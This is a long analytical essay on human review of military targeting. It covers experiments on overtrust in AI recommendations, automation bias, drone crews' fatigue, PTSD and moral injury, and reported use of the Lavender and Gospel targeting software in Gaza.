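People behave differently when the evidence disappears before they decide. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments with 558 people in total, 135 in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for less than a second each, all marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

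When the robot disagreed, people changed their answer 58% of the time in the laboratory and 67% of the time online, even though the robot had told them it could make mistakes. Before the task, the researchers had also shown participants pictures of civilians, including children, and the aftermath of a drone strike.

UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's press summary, reports that first choices were right about 70% of the time and final choices about 50%. In the paper, first answers were 72% correct in the laboratory and 65% online, and accuracy fell to 54% and 41%, respectively, in the rounds where the robot disagreed. In the other half of the rounds, the robot agreed and people almost always kept their answer, so final accuracy over all rounds was about 63% in the laboratory and 53% online. The robot's advice still clearly reduced accuracy, but the press summary's "about 50%" makes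 the laboratory result look worse than it was.

It is tempting to call these participants gullible, but a simple calculation makes their behaviour easier to understand. Suppose a person is right with probability *p*, an adviser is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. With only two possible answers, exactly one of them is right when they disagree, so

P(adviser is right, if they disagree) = *q*(1 − *p*) / [*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*)]

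When a person and an adviser disagree, the adviser is more likely to be right if its accuracy, *q*, is greater than the person's, *p*. People should therefore switch answers if they believe the adviser is more accurate than they are. If a person is right 72% of the time, an adviser with 85% accuracy would be right in 69% of their disagreements. A robot that answers at random would be right in only 28%, so the person should ignore it.

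The participants went wrong in estimating *p* and *q*. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. In both experiments, people were on average about 55% confident in their first answer, although 65% to 72% of those answers were right. Nobody told them during the task whether they or the robot had been correct, so they couldn't find out that their estimates were wrong.

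The robot also misled people when it happened to agree with them. Their confidence rose by about 16 percentage points, even though its agreement was no evidence that they were right. The screeners' messages encouraged the Uruzgan pilot in much the same way. In a real strike cell, a more confident reviewer may be less willing to listen to the next person who raises a doubt.

The robot's appearance mattered little. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, people changed their answer 68% of the time with a humanoid robot and 65% of the time with a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box. Targeting software looks much more like the text box, so these robot experiments are more relevant to it than they might seem.

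Moral choices are even harder to check because they may have no agreed right answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser on simulated command tasks (*Robots in the moral loop*, 2025). The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. Their adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians, and 30 of the 62 changed their choice. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

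Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice, so the first recommendation had little lasting effect on about half of them. The experiment also had no group that answered the same question three times without advice. Some cadets may simply have been reconsidering a hard choice, or may have thought the researchers wanted a new answer.

### Human advisers and machine advisers

People follow bad advice from other people too, and several of the experiments suggest that the source makes little difference. In Tossell's study, 49% of cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a human adviser changed their choice after the first recommendation. The West Point cadets also changed their answers about equally often for the AI and the human analyst. Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser for comparison, so their participants' deference may have had little to do with the adviser being a machine.

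The largest experimental study with military personnel found that they distrusted the software they were asked to use. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, describes it in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The three published it in the Journal of Conflict Resolution as *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They tested a close replica of a real targeting tool in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

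Shereshevsky reports that the study found no evidence of automation bias, and fairly argues that legal scholars have too often assumed this bias without testing for it. The finding is narrower than it may sound, because the study mainly compares two sources of information. Someone who approves nearly everything from both sources would show no preference for the machine but would still be a poor check on it. Lower approval for the software could also mean that people stopped more bad strikes, more good ones, or both. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

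The result also seems at odds with press reports of very short reviews in Gaza. But people answering a survey about a few strikes have time to distrust the software, and they might behave differently with a long queue of targets and a commander waiting.

Rejecting a machine's advice can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

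Surveys of officers' attitudes help explain what makes a system acceptable, but they are a poor substitute for watching people use one. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. It was a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of a description to find out which ones affect people's answers. Officers said they would trust AI in strategic decisions more if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise, if a human kept some control, and if international bodies supervised its use. In a survey described by the Modern War Institute, respondents each rated nine such scenarios and questioned the merits of teaming with machines in a war against a near-equal power.

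Officers who express such doubts may still accept a wrong recommendation. In the West Point experiment, general trust in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice. In Holbrook's experiments, people who considered the robot intelligent were more likely to defer to it. This suggests that opinions about a specific tool matter more than opinions about AI in general. However, participants rated the robot after the task and may have been justifying what they had done.

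### Why people check a reliable machine less

The West Point experiment's advice, the Australian labels and Holbrook's robot were all no more accurate than chance. No armed force would knowingly buy a targeting tool that inaccurate. A better tool makes fewer mistakes, but people also tend to look for them less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied between high and low.

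Reviewers skip checks partly out of laziness, but also because checking may rarely turn up a mistake. If a check takes ten minutes and one recommendation in ten is wrong, a reviewer who checks everything finds a mistake about every 100 minutes. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it takes about 167 hours. Meanwhile, colleagues who skip the checks finish sooner and are almost never caught accepting a wrong recommendation. The reviewer also sees too few mistakes to learn what they look like.

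The invented numbers below illustrate how a reviewer's reliance on a tool affects its overall safety. An alert reviewer stops 80% of wrong recommendations, while one who has come to rely on the tool stops 25%.

| Tool and reviewer | Wrong per 1,000 | Stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor tool, alert reviewer | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Good tool, alert reviewer | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Good tool, relaxed reviewer | 20 | 5 | 15 |
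| Good tool on unfamiliar targets, relaxed reviewer | 100 | 25 | 75 |

With the good tool, fewer errors get through even if the reviewer relaxes, so an armed force could reasonably prefer it. But planners who assume the reviewer is as alert as before will expect 4 errors and get 15. The result is worse in the last row, where the tool has become as unreliable as the poor one but the reviewer keeps the habits that suited the good one. This could happen if the enemy changes tactics or the war moves to a city where the software has never been used.

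The Australian cadets' loss of trust after the first mistake may come from the same process as excessive trust. People estimate a machine's reliability from the few results they have seen, so an early mistake makes them too suspicious of a good tool, and a long run of correct answers makes them too comfortable with a tool that is about to fail.

### What has reduced wrong reliance

There is less evidence on remedies than on the problem, at least for military tasks. The best-tested remedy is to show people the information behind a recommendation. In the Israeli study, more detailed information eliminated the gap in approval between the software and human officers. According to the abstract, explanations also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

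The gap closed because people became more willing to accept the software's recommendations relative to the human officers', which is an improvement only if the recommendations are good. An explanation that is easy to follow can make a wrong recommendation more convincing, especially if both draw on the same outdated database entry. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, particularly among people who know little about AI. According to the same review, the most effective designs get users to question the output and verify it independently. For a building on a target list, the software might require an analyst to open a recent image or search for the site's name before it accepts an approval.

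People could also see how well a tool has performed in tests. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had supposedly undergone extensive testing as for one still in testing. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But although the cadets' response was sensible, the description had nothing to do with accuracy in the experiment, because chance decided whether either adviser was right. A test record can help a reviewer if it is honest and covers the kind of target at hand. If it comes from a sales brochure, it may only make the reviewer less careful.

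Training is a popular recommendation, and the cadets' lower error rate gives it some support. But none of these experiments randomly assigned people to training, so they can't separate its effect from the academy's selection of students or the cadets' motivation. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend adding AI-assisted scenarios to military training so that operators learn the software's limits. Trainers could plant known errors in these scenarios and measure how many each person finds. This would also provide the feedback that Holbrook's participants never got. But the Australian results suggest that people who see too many planted errors may learn to ignore the tool altogether.

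An easier option is to ask for a person's judgment before showing the machine's. All the participants in the West Point and Holbrook experiments answered first, as did the cadets in Tossell's study, but most of Holbrook's participants abandoned their answers when the robot disagreed. Answering first may still have helped, and operators who see the recommendation first could do worse. Researchers would have to run the same task in both orders to find out.

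### What the experiments leave out

Participants in these experiments know that nobody will die. The West Point cadets took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. Holbrook's participants said they took the task seriously, and they were less likely to change an answer that had marked the target as civilian, which suggests they did. But it is hard to predict how real stakes would affect reviewers. They might check a recommendation more carefully because they fear killing a child, or accept it faster because they fear for troops under fire.

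The tasks were also short, so we can learn little from them about attention over long watches. Most participants were students or cadets around 20 years old, and few had done anything like the job being studied. The Israeli study is a partial exception, since it used military personnel and a replica of a real tool. Experienced analysts know more about what a school or a weapons store looks like from above. But they may also have spent years with a tool that was nearly always right, which the reliability research suggests could make them less careful than a cadet using it for the first time.

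Participants also decided alone. The person who noticed an error could correct it at once, so the experiments mostly measure the first of the four steps to a catch. In Uruzgan and Minab, people noticed important facts, but those facts didn't reach anyone who could use them. A reviewer who doubts a recommendation in a real strike cell may have to tell a senior officer who has already approved it. To study this, researchers would need to test whole teams, give one member evidence that the machine is wrong, and track whether it reaches the commander. Kahn and colleagues also suggest team-based experiments, because individual tests of automation bias won't reveal whether an organisation's procedures direct people to trust software too much.

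The most important gap concerns errors that the machine never flags. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could measure only how often people follow wrong advice, since participants could correct an answer only after advice appeared. The other experiments also gave people a particular target to judge. When a tool gives no warning, the reviewer has no disagreement to think about and no obvious reason to look again. An experiment could give analysts a list of 200 buildings, have the software warn them about most of the protected ones, and count how many of the remaining protected buildings they find. Some analysts should get the same list without the software, to show whether the absence of a warning makes people less likely to look.

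## Fatigue, attention and moral injury among crews

The volunteers in those experiments made only a few quick decisions. A drone crew may watch one house for a 12-hour shift at the end of a week of such shifts, and some of its members may already have seen a missile kill someone they did not mean to hit. Tiredness and distress could affect whether people notice an error and whether they act on it. The US Air Force has studied both in its crews since the mid-2000s, but it has published far less about how many mistakes those crews make. Any link between a crew's condition and the errors it catches therefore rests mostly on laboratory work and inference.

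### Shifts, sleep and staffing

In *Effects of Shift Work and Sustained Operations*, Thompson, Lopez and colleagues (2006) tested 28 pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff who were flying Predator drones over Iraq and Afghanistan from a base in Nevada. Their mood, alertness, mental performance and flying all got worse over the course of a shift, whatever time it began. Nearly 55% potentially met the criteria for shift work sleep disorder, in which irregular hours cause insomnia or sleepiness. Crews reported moderate to high boredom, and those who were more bored responded more slowly.

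The squadron then changed its schedule. Pilots had been switching shifts every week, and under the new system crews worked six days, took three off and switched once a month. A year later, *A Resurvey of Shift Work-Related Fatigue* (Tvaryanas, Platte and colleagues, 2008) surveyed 66 pilots and sensor operators and found that fatigue had barely changed. Nearly half met a diagnostic threshold for sleepiness at which the researchers expected performance and safety to suffer. Computer simulations of other schedules found none that were better. The researchers concluded that the squadron had too few people to give anyone enough time to recover. *Fatigue in pilots of remotely piloted aircraft* (Tvaryanas and MacPherson, 2009) seems to describe the same survey, so it probably isn't independent confirmation.

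Burnout is longer-lasting exhaustion from work, often with cynicism about whether the work matters. Ouma, Chappelle and Salinas surveyed 296 Predator and Reaper operators about it in 2011. According to the summary in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014), 14–26% were highly exhausted, meaning they felt burned out or emotionally drained at least one day a week, and 7–17% were highly cynical. *U.S. Air Force Special Operations Command Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operator Fatigue Levels* (Scheiman, Chappelle and Sanford, 2018) gives the higher figure in each range for active-duty crews and the lower for the Air National Guard and reserves.

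Scheiman and her co-authors surveyed 72 of the 145 operators in a Reaper squadron that had lengthened its shifts from 8 to 12 hours because it was short of staff. Crews worked five shifts in a row, at least 60 hours a week. The share of answers that described the respondent as sleepy rose from 30% before missions to 48% afterwards among pilots, and from 16% to 38% among sensor operators. These percentages appear to count survey forms, which people could fill in on several days. The pilots' figures fit 19 of 64 forms before missions and 22 of 46 after them, so part of the rise could reflect which pilots filled in the second form.

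The researchers also asked crews to rate their own performance during a shift, from −3 (their worst) to 3 (their best), with 0 as their average:

| Shift | At the start | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | After 9 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 0.66 | 1.86 | 0.97 | 0.00 | −1.06 |
| PM | 1.29 | 1.63 | 0.20 | −0.66 | −1.49 |

By their own account, crews performed best about three hours into a shift, and the four hours added by the longer shift were among their worst. About 62% of respondents said fatigue was hurting their performance, and some worried about falling asleep while driving home. But tired people can be poor judges of their own performance. Leaders had also requested the study because they were worried about this squadron, so it was probably more tired than most.

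The Government Accountability Office reported a shortage of drone pilots in 2014. In 2020 it found that the Air Force still had too few pilots and sensor operators to meet its own staffing targets.

### Long watches and rare sights

Even well-rested people find it hard to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth (1948) had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Most of the later laboratory studies reviewed by Thompson and colleagues found that performance starts to drop after 20 to 35 minutes. In one, it dropped within three minutes, and the response rate eventually settled at 70–80% of its starting level. Later studies also found this decline in more complex monitoring, which early research on air traffic control had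 suggested might be immune.

If a crew's chance of noticing an error fell by the same proportion, from 0.7 to between 0.49 and 0.56, the chance of a catch would fall from 0.30 to between 0.21 and 0.24. This assumes the other three steps keep their invented values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9. A real crew's decline might be smaller, because conversation, radio traffic and a moving picture help keep it awake, but its shifts are also many times longer than a laboratory session.

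People also miss rare things more often than common ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task loosely based on baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Later experiments by Wolfe's group found that people searching for rare targets also raised fewer false alarms. They wanted more evidence before reporting a target, though their eyesight was no worse. This caution matters for drone crews because it is sensible when errors are rare and most objections turn out to be mistaken.

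The 30% figure may be too high for a strike cell. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many of the misses disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that some volunteers were pressing "no" out of habit. A crew following a car also has longer to think. But a child in aerial video can appear as a few dark pixels for a second or two, and a crew may work for months without seeing one beside an approved target.

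Scheiman's crews described themselves as better at concentrating on one task than at switching between tasks. Concentration is useful for keeping a camera on a moving truck, but less useful for noticing a family who walk into the frame.

### Tiredness and mistaken identity

No published study seems to compare how tired drone crews were with how often they misidentified the people on their screens. The closest is probably Barnes and Matz's *Crew Simulations for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Applications* (1998), in which four two-person crews each carried out three simulated missions of 8 to 10 hours. According to its abstract, their performance did not decline over a mission or from one day to the next, and the data only "suggest possible problems" at night. Both Thompson and Tvaryanas cite the study as showing that crews became significantly worse at detecting and recognising targets at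 night, but that is a stronger claim than the abstract makes, and eight people are too few to settle the matter either way.

Other evidence is less direct. A 2002 simulation described by Tvaryanas and colleagues predicted almost three times as many mishaps with a tired crew as with a rested one, but nobody had checked the model against real flights. In *Performance and Psychophysiological Measures of Fatigue Effects on Aviation Related Tasks*, Wilson, Caldwell and Russell kept people awake for a night and tested them five times on three tasks, including one with an uninhabited aircraft. They found that performance got worse. Tiredness probably also makes it harder to tell a rifle from a walking stick, but nobody has measured how much harder, and the effect might be small compared with that of a wrong label or a missing phone line.

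Armed forces know when each crew member's shift began and which strikes later turned out to be mistaken, so they could check, without an experiment, whether mistakes cluster in the last hours of long shifts. Investigators of the Kunduz attack listed fatigue among its causes, but a single case cannot show whether such a pattern exists.

### How common post-traumatic stress is

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) involves unwanted memories of a terrible event, avoidance of reminders, and constant alarm that disturbs sleep and concentration. In the 2014 survey by Chappelle and colleagues, 1,084 Air Force drone operators rated 17 symptoms from 1 to 5 on a standard checklist. Operators met the criteria for PTSD if they rated at least one symptom of intrusive memory, three of avoidance and two of arousal at 3 or higher. Forty-seven operators (4.3%) met the criteria.

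Only 17 of the 47 met a different criterion, a total score of 50 or more, which is a common cut-off for high risk. The table lists these results alongside others from the research literature.

| Group | Measure | Rate of PTSD |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force drone crews | Diagnosis in medical records | Under 1% |
| 1,084 Air Force drone operators | Checklist score of 50 or more | 1.6% |
| The same 1,084 operators | Pattern of symptoms | 4.3% |
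| 715 operators exposed to a traumatic event | Pattern of symptoms, newer criteria | 6.15% |
| US Army drone operators | New cases within 24 months | 8.2% |
| Troops returning from deployment | Various | Mostly 10–18% |

The 6.15% figure comes from Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria*. This later survey covered only operators who had witnessed at least one traumatic event at work, so it does not show that PTSD became more common after 2014. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) cite the Army figure in their review, *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*. They also claim that drone operators have PTSD about as often as, or more often than, some combat troops, which fits poorly with the numbers they give.

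Drone crews and crews of crewed aircraft seem to have fairly similar mental health. A 2013 study of medical records by Otto and Webber, cited by Chappelle and colleagues, found about the same rate of mental health problems in drone pilots as in pilots who deployed with crewed aircraft. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) reports questionnaire results from 41 drone operators in Israel, most of whom had viewed battlefield scenes. Their average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level for a diagnosis, though a few operators could still have been very unwell.

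Much higher figures are usually for something broader than PTSD. A French military psychiatrist told The Hospitalist that nearly half of drone operators show signs of psychological distress, mainly anxiety. There is less research on the analysts who screen the video, though they may see as much death as pilots do. In a 2014 study, about 20% of Air Force intelligence analysts had symptoms of distress, which is also a broader category than PTSD. The US defence act for 2026 orders a study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout that covers sensor operators and intelligence staff as well as pilots, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

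Long hours predicted PTSD in both of Chappelle's surveys. In 2014, operators who worked 51 hours a week or more were 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less, and those with more than two years in the post were 2.6 times as likely as newer operators. In the 2019 survey, operators also had higher odds of PTSD if they had more often watched enemy forces kill bystanders or felt partly responsible when bystanders were hurt or killed. This held whether or not anyone had foreseen the risk to the bystanders, so an accurate harm estimate did not seem to protect the crew from distress.

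### What crews may not admit

All these surveys depend on people reporting symptoms to their employer. Aircrew have reason to withhold them, since a psychiatric diagnosis can stop them from flying. The 2014 survey was anonymous, but commanders sent out the invitation, and Chappelle and colleagues acknowledge that some operators may have doubted the anonymity or played down their symptoms. The gap between the 4.3% in the survey and the less than 1% in medical records suggests that many people with symptoms never see a doctor about them.

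About half of the operators did not respond to the survey. If none of the nonrespondents had PTSD, the true rate would be about 2%; if they had it twice as often as respondents, it would be about 6.5%. The response rate was lowest in special operations, at 27%, compared with 57% in the main combat command. Earlier research had found the most exhaustion in special operations, so the survey may have underrepresented the most exhausted operators. But the bias could also go the other way, because operators unhappy with their hours had a reason to take part.

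Military samples have other weaknesses. The Air Force selects its crews, and those who cope worst may leave before researchers survey them. A quarter of the 2014 respondents had been in combat before they joined a drone unit, so some of their symptoms may date from then.

### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. *Moral injury in modern warfare* (Braun, 2026), an essay by an Israeli psychiatrist, distinguishes it from PTSD, which centres on fear in response to a threat. Moral injury is about responsibility and trust, so people can suffer it after a strike without ever having been afraid. Braun does not treat it as a psychiatric diagnosis. On this view, a long chain of command changes how people experience their part in what happened, but doesn't create the injury. For example, a sensor operator who held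 the laser on a house may feel guilty for a decision that five other people also made.

A PTSD checklist asks about symptoms such as nightmares and jumpiness. Moral injury scales ask whether someone has done, failed to prevent or witnessed something that violated their values, and then about guilt, shame and loss of trust. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* (2026) cites a survey of 1,232 veterans, health workers and first responders in which nearly half reported exposure to such events. Exposure alone doesn't establish moral injury, since many people go through these events without lasting harm.

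Moral injury and PTSD overlap only partly. Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026) reports correlations of 0.47 to 0.58 between scores for the two among Ukrainians three years into the full-scale war. Squaring these shows that either score accounts for only 22–34% of the variation in the other, so a PTSD survey will overlook many people with a moral injury. These were Ukrainians in general, and no one seems to have published a rate of moral injury for drone crews based on a dedicated scale. The closest evidence is Chappelle's finding about responsibility for bystanders, where the cause looks like moral injury but he measured PTSD.

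### Ukrainian operators

*UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026), a study for the Ukrainian charity Veteran Hub, draws on interviews conducted between March and June 2026 with former drone operators, including 27 who had been in combat before they flew drones and 12 who had not. Unlike a crew in Nevada, they worked close to the front, where Russian forces hunted them, and they were defending their own country.

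Many of the operators found it worse to watch Ukrainian infantry come under attack and be unable to help than to kill enemy soldiers, which most did not describe as the hardest part of the job. Some who flew only reconnaissance missions wished they could strike. Chappelle's finding about bystanders killed by enemy forces similarly suggests that watching a death one cannot prevent does psychological harm. This kind of distress could make an operator quicker to fire.

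Some veterans suffered over the strikes themselves. One thought of Ukrainian soldiers whenever he hit Russian ones, and found every mission painful. Others described going numb. One said he had struck at first with anger, then with excitement, until it "all turned into just… work". Another no longer saw enemy soldiers as human beings like himself, and wondered if this was a defence mechanism.

Situations with civilians nearby were fairly common. One veteran recalled Russian soldiers in a building with civilians sheltering in the basement. His unit could have dropped munitions from a drone but held back because a rule prohibited such strikes and because, he said, "We're still human beings". Other strikes went ahead with civilians in the area. One participant justified this by citing the brigade's duty to protect its infantry, and some argued that civilians who had not evacuated had accepted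 the risk. Many of the veterans said their unit or brigade usually made such decisions collectively rather than leaving them to the operator alone.

These accounts are valuable because few other sources describe restraint by drone crews in this war. But they come from volunteers remembering their own conduct, and the veterans saw sparing civilians as a fundamental difference between themselves and the Russians. A veteran who had ignored a civilian on the screen would have found that hard to admit to an interviewer.

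### Does distress cloud judgment, or does reluctance prevent mistakes?

Some researchers worry that distressed crews make worse decisions, while others value the reluctance behind that distress. *At the edge of war* (2026), an article on military chaplains, argues that soldiers need to preserve their moral compass to avoid sliding into dehumanisation. If so, an operator who still finds killing hard might be more likely to stop a bad strike.

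The argument that PTSD clouds operators' judgment relies mainly on symptoms. In the 2014 survey, 77% of operators who met the criteria for PTSD had difficulty concentrating, compared with 12% of the others. The comparison is partly circular, because difficulty concentrating counts towards meeting those criteria. Nobody compared the two groups' decisions. For a commander who wants fewer mistakes, PTSD may be a smaller problem than poor sleep. Nearly a third of operators without PTSD had trouble sleeping, and they outnumbered those with both problems by roughly seven or eight to one.

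Evidence that reluctance prevents mistakes consists mostly of anecdotes, such as those about the pilots who refused Talon Anvil's doubtful targets and the Ukrainian unit that spared the basement. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Holbrook's participants held more firmly to answers that spared a civilian, but most of the Australian cadets would have shot the man with the odd camera.

Both claims can be true, because they concern different parts of a decision. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such choices, separates how well people can tell a wrong target from a sound one (*d*) from how much evidence of a mistake they need before they object (*k*):

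P(stopping a wrong strike) = 1 − Φ(*k* − *d*)

P(stopping a sound strike) = 1 − Φ(*k*)

Φ is the share of a normal curve that lies below a given value. Tiredness probably lowers *d*. Reluctance to kill lowers *k*, while long experience of targets that turn out to be correct raises it, as in Wolfe's experiments. The table uses invented values for 1,000 proposed strikes, 50 of them on wrong targets.

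| Crew | *d* | *k* | Wrong strikes stopped | Sound strikes stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 1.5 | 35 | 63 |
| Alert and reluctant | 2 | 1 | 42 | 151 |
| Alert, but seldom sees an error | 2 | 2 | 25 | 22 |
| Tired | 1 | 1.5 | 15 | 63 |
| Tired and reluctant | 1 | 1 | 25 | 151 |

Reluctance helps in both cases, but the tired and reluctant crew still stops fewer wrong strikes than the alert crew with an ordinary threshold, and it stops more than twice as many sound ones. Whether stopping those sound strikes is acceptable depends on the circumstances. Postponing an attack on a warehouse may do no harm, but people may die if a crew holds fire as enemy soldiers close in on a patrol.

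Reluctance to kill also differs from distress. An operator can be very careful about killing and still sleep well, and much of the distress in the surveys comes after a strike, too late to prevent it. People who care more about strangers on a screen may both object more often and suffer more when a strike goes wrong. Surveys might then show that distressed operators had stopped more strikes, even if distress had only made them worse at their jobs. To separate the effects of reluctance and distress, researchers would have to measure crews' attitudes before combat, then count both the sound and the wrong strikes they stop.

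An armed force can be more cautious without its crews having to suffer for it. It can order a lower *k*, as the Obama administration tried to do when it required "near certainty" for strikes in Pakistan. The Ukrainian unit that spared the basement also had a rule that supported restraint, so its operators didn't have to rely on reluctance alone to stop the strike. Where the brigade put its infantry first, an operator's misgivings may have made little difference.

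## AI target recommendations in use: Gaza, Somalia and Iran

The Ukrainian operators who spared a basement full of civilians knew the building, but an officer who approves names from a computer-ranked list may never see the people on it. How much the officer can notice depends on what the software displays and how much of the underlying evidence the rules require someone to open. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States in Somalia, Syria, Iraq and Iran. Unlike the researchers who tested cadets at West Point, outsiders don't know which of these recommendations were wrong, so they have to rely on officers' testimony, official totals and counts of the dead.

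### How Lavender and Gospel produce targets

Lavender is software that recommends people as targets. The fullest account of it is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation with the news site Local Call that drew on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. By their account, the software learned which characteristics known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad shared, then rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of characteristics such a machine might use, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months.

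Officers chose a cut-off rating, and everyone above it became a potential target. Other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked these people and alerted an officer when they came home, where the army usually bombed them.

Gospel recommends buildings as targets. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Elliott, 2024) infers from public descriptions that it looks for places that recur in the intelligence about a particular militant, which would often be the family home. This can link a person to a building, but somebody still has to find out whether the building has any military use.

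Some of Lavender's errors probably came from its training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told +972 that the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained this way is more likely to flag people who communicate like civil servants, and a reviewer can't detect that bias by looking at one name.

### What a 10% error rate implied

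About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They judged that the software had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases, and the army then let officers adopt its recommendations without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, the list held about 37,000 people. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of them would have been listed by mistake. If the sample was 300 people, the true error rate could be from about 7% to 14% because of sampling error, or 2,600 to 5,200 people.

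The cut-off is a bigger source of doubt, because a sample taken at one cut-off is a poor guide to the names that a lower one adds. An officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police and civil defence workers. If, for example, 5% of the 20,000 highest-rated people and 16% of the next 17,000 were listed in error, the whole list would still be about 10% wrong, but an officer checking the added names would meet mistakes about three times as often as one working at the top of the list.

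The 3,700 is also an estimate of how many names were wrong, not of how many people were killed by mistake. The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs, yet the general approval to rely on Lavender reportedly came about two weeks in. B. said "thousands" were killed. Nobody outside the army knows how many people it attacked because of a Lavender rating and a brief check.

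### What the 20 seconds covered

The brief check was to make sure that the target was male, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage and did dozens a day. The famous 20-second figure is one officer's description of his own work. The Guardian's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, relied on the same six officers, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure, and Fortune (2024) said it could not verify the unnamed sources' claims.

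In B.'s account, permission to bomb also depended on a separate examination of the expected civilian harm, though retellings often treat the 20 seconds as the whole review. This second check was weak at first, and B. said that in the first week officers "didn't really count people" in the houses.

Checking 37,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, which 50 officers could complete in half a working day. At 20 minutes each, they would need 31 working days, and at two hours each, 185. These totals help explain why commanders wanted a short check, but they don't explain very well why B. spent only 20 seconds on each target. His "dozens" of checks a day would have taken half an hour at most. He presumably had other work, but spending two minutes on each of 50 targets would have taken him less than two hours.

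More time would have helped only if the rules had also required a different check. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. An officer who checks only for a male voice would approve those strikes whether the check lasts 20 seconds or 20 minutes. To notice the mistake, someone would have to compare the voice with a recording of the militant or review the intelligence behind the rating.

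When the army asked staff to check the sample by hand, they found the 10% that were wrong, which is how the figure is known. The army dropped this human check for junior targets while knowing roughly how many errors would get through.

Some of the officers defended that choice. One argued that a junior militant was not worth an intelligence officer's time. B. said he trusted "a statistical mechanism" more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His worry is reasonable, and Lavender might have made fewer mistakes than grieving reviewers. But that is a guess, because there is no published error rate for the older process, in which officers cross-checked the evidence against each of a few dozen senior commanders.

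### The limits that commanders set

Even a perfect identity check would have left most of the danger to civilians in place. If 100 strikes on family homes each killed the target and five relatives, and 10 of the targets were not militants, the strikes would kill 510 civilians, made up of 500 relatives and the 10 men. If reviewers caught all 10 mistakes, 450 civilians would still die. In this example, the number of relatives commanders are willing to kill affects the civilian death toll much more than the software's accuracy does.

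Two officers told +972 that in the first weeks commanders allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and several said the limit for a senior commander could exceed 100. B. said the limit for juniors later fell to five, which made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could no longer strike when the whole family was home. The lower limit therefore stopped strikes that checking whether the target was male or female would have allowed. Commanders then raised the limit again.

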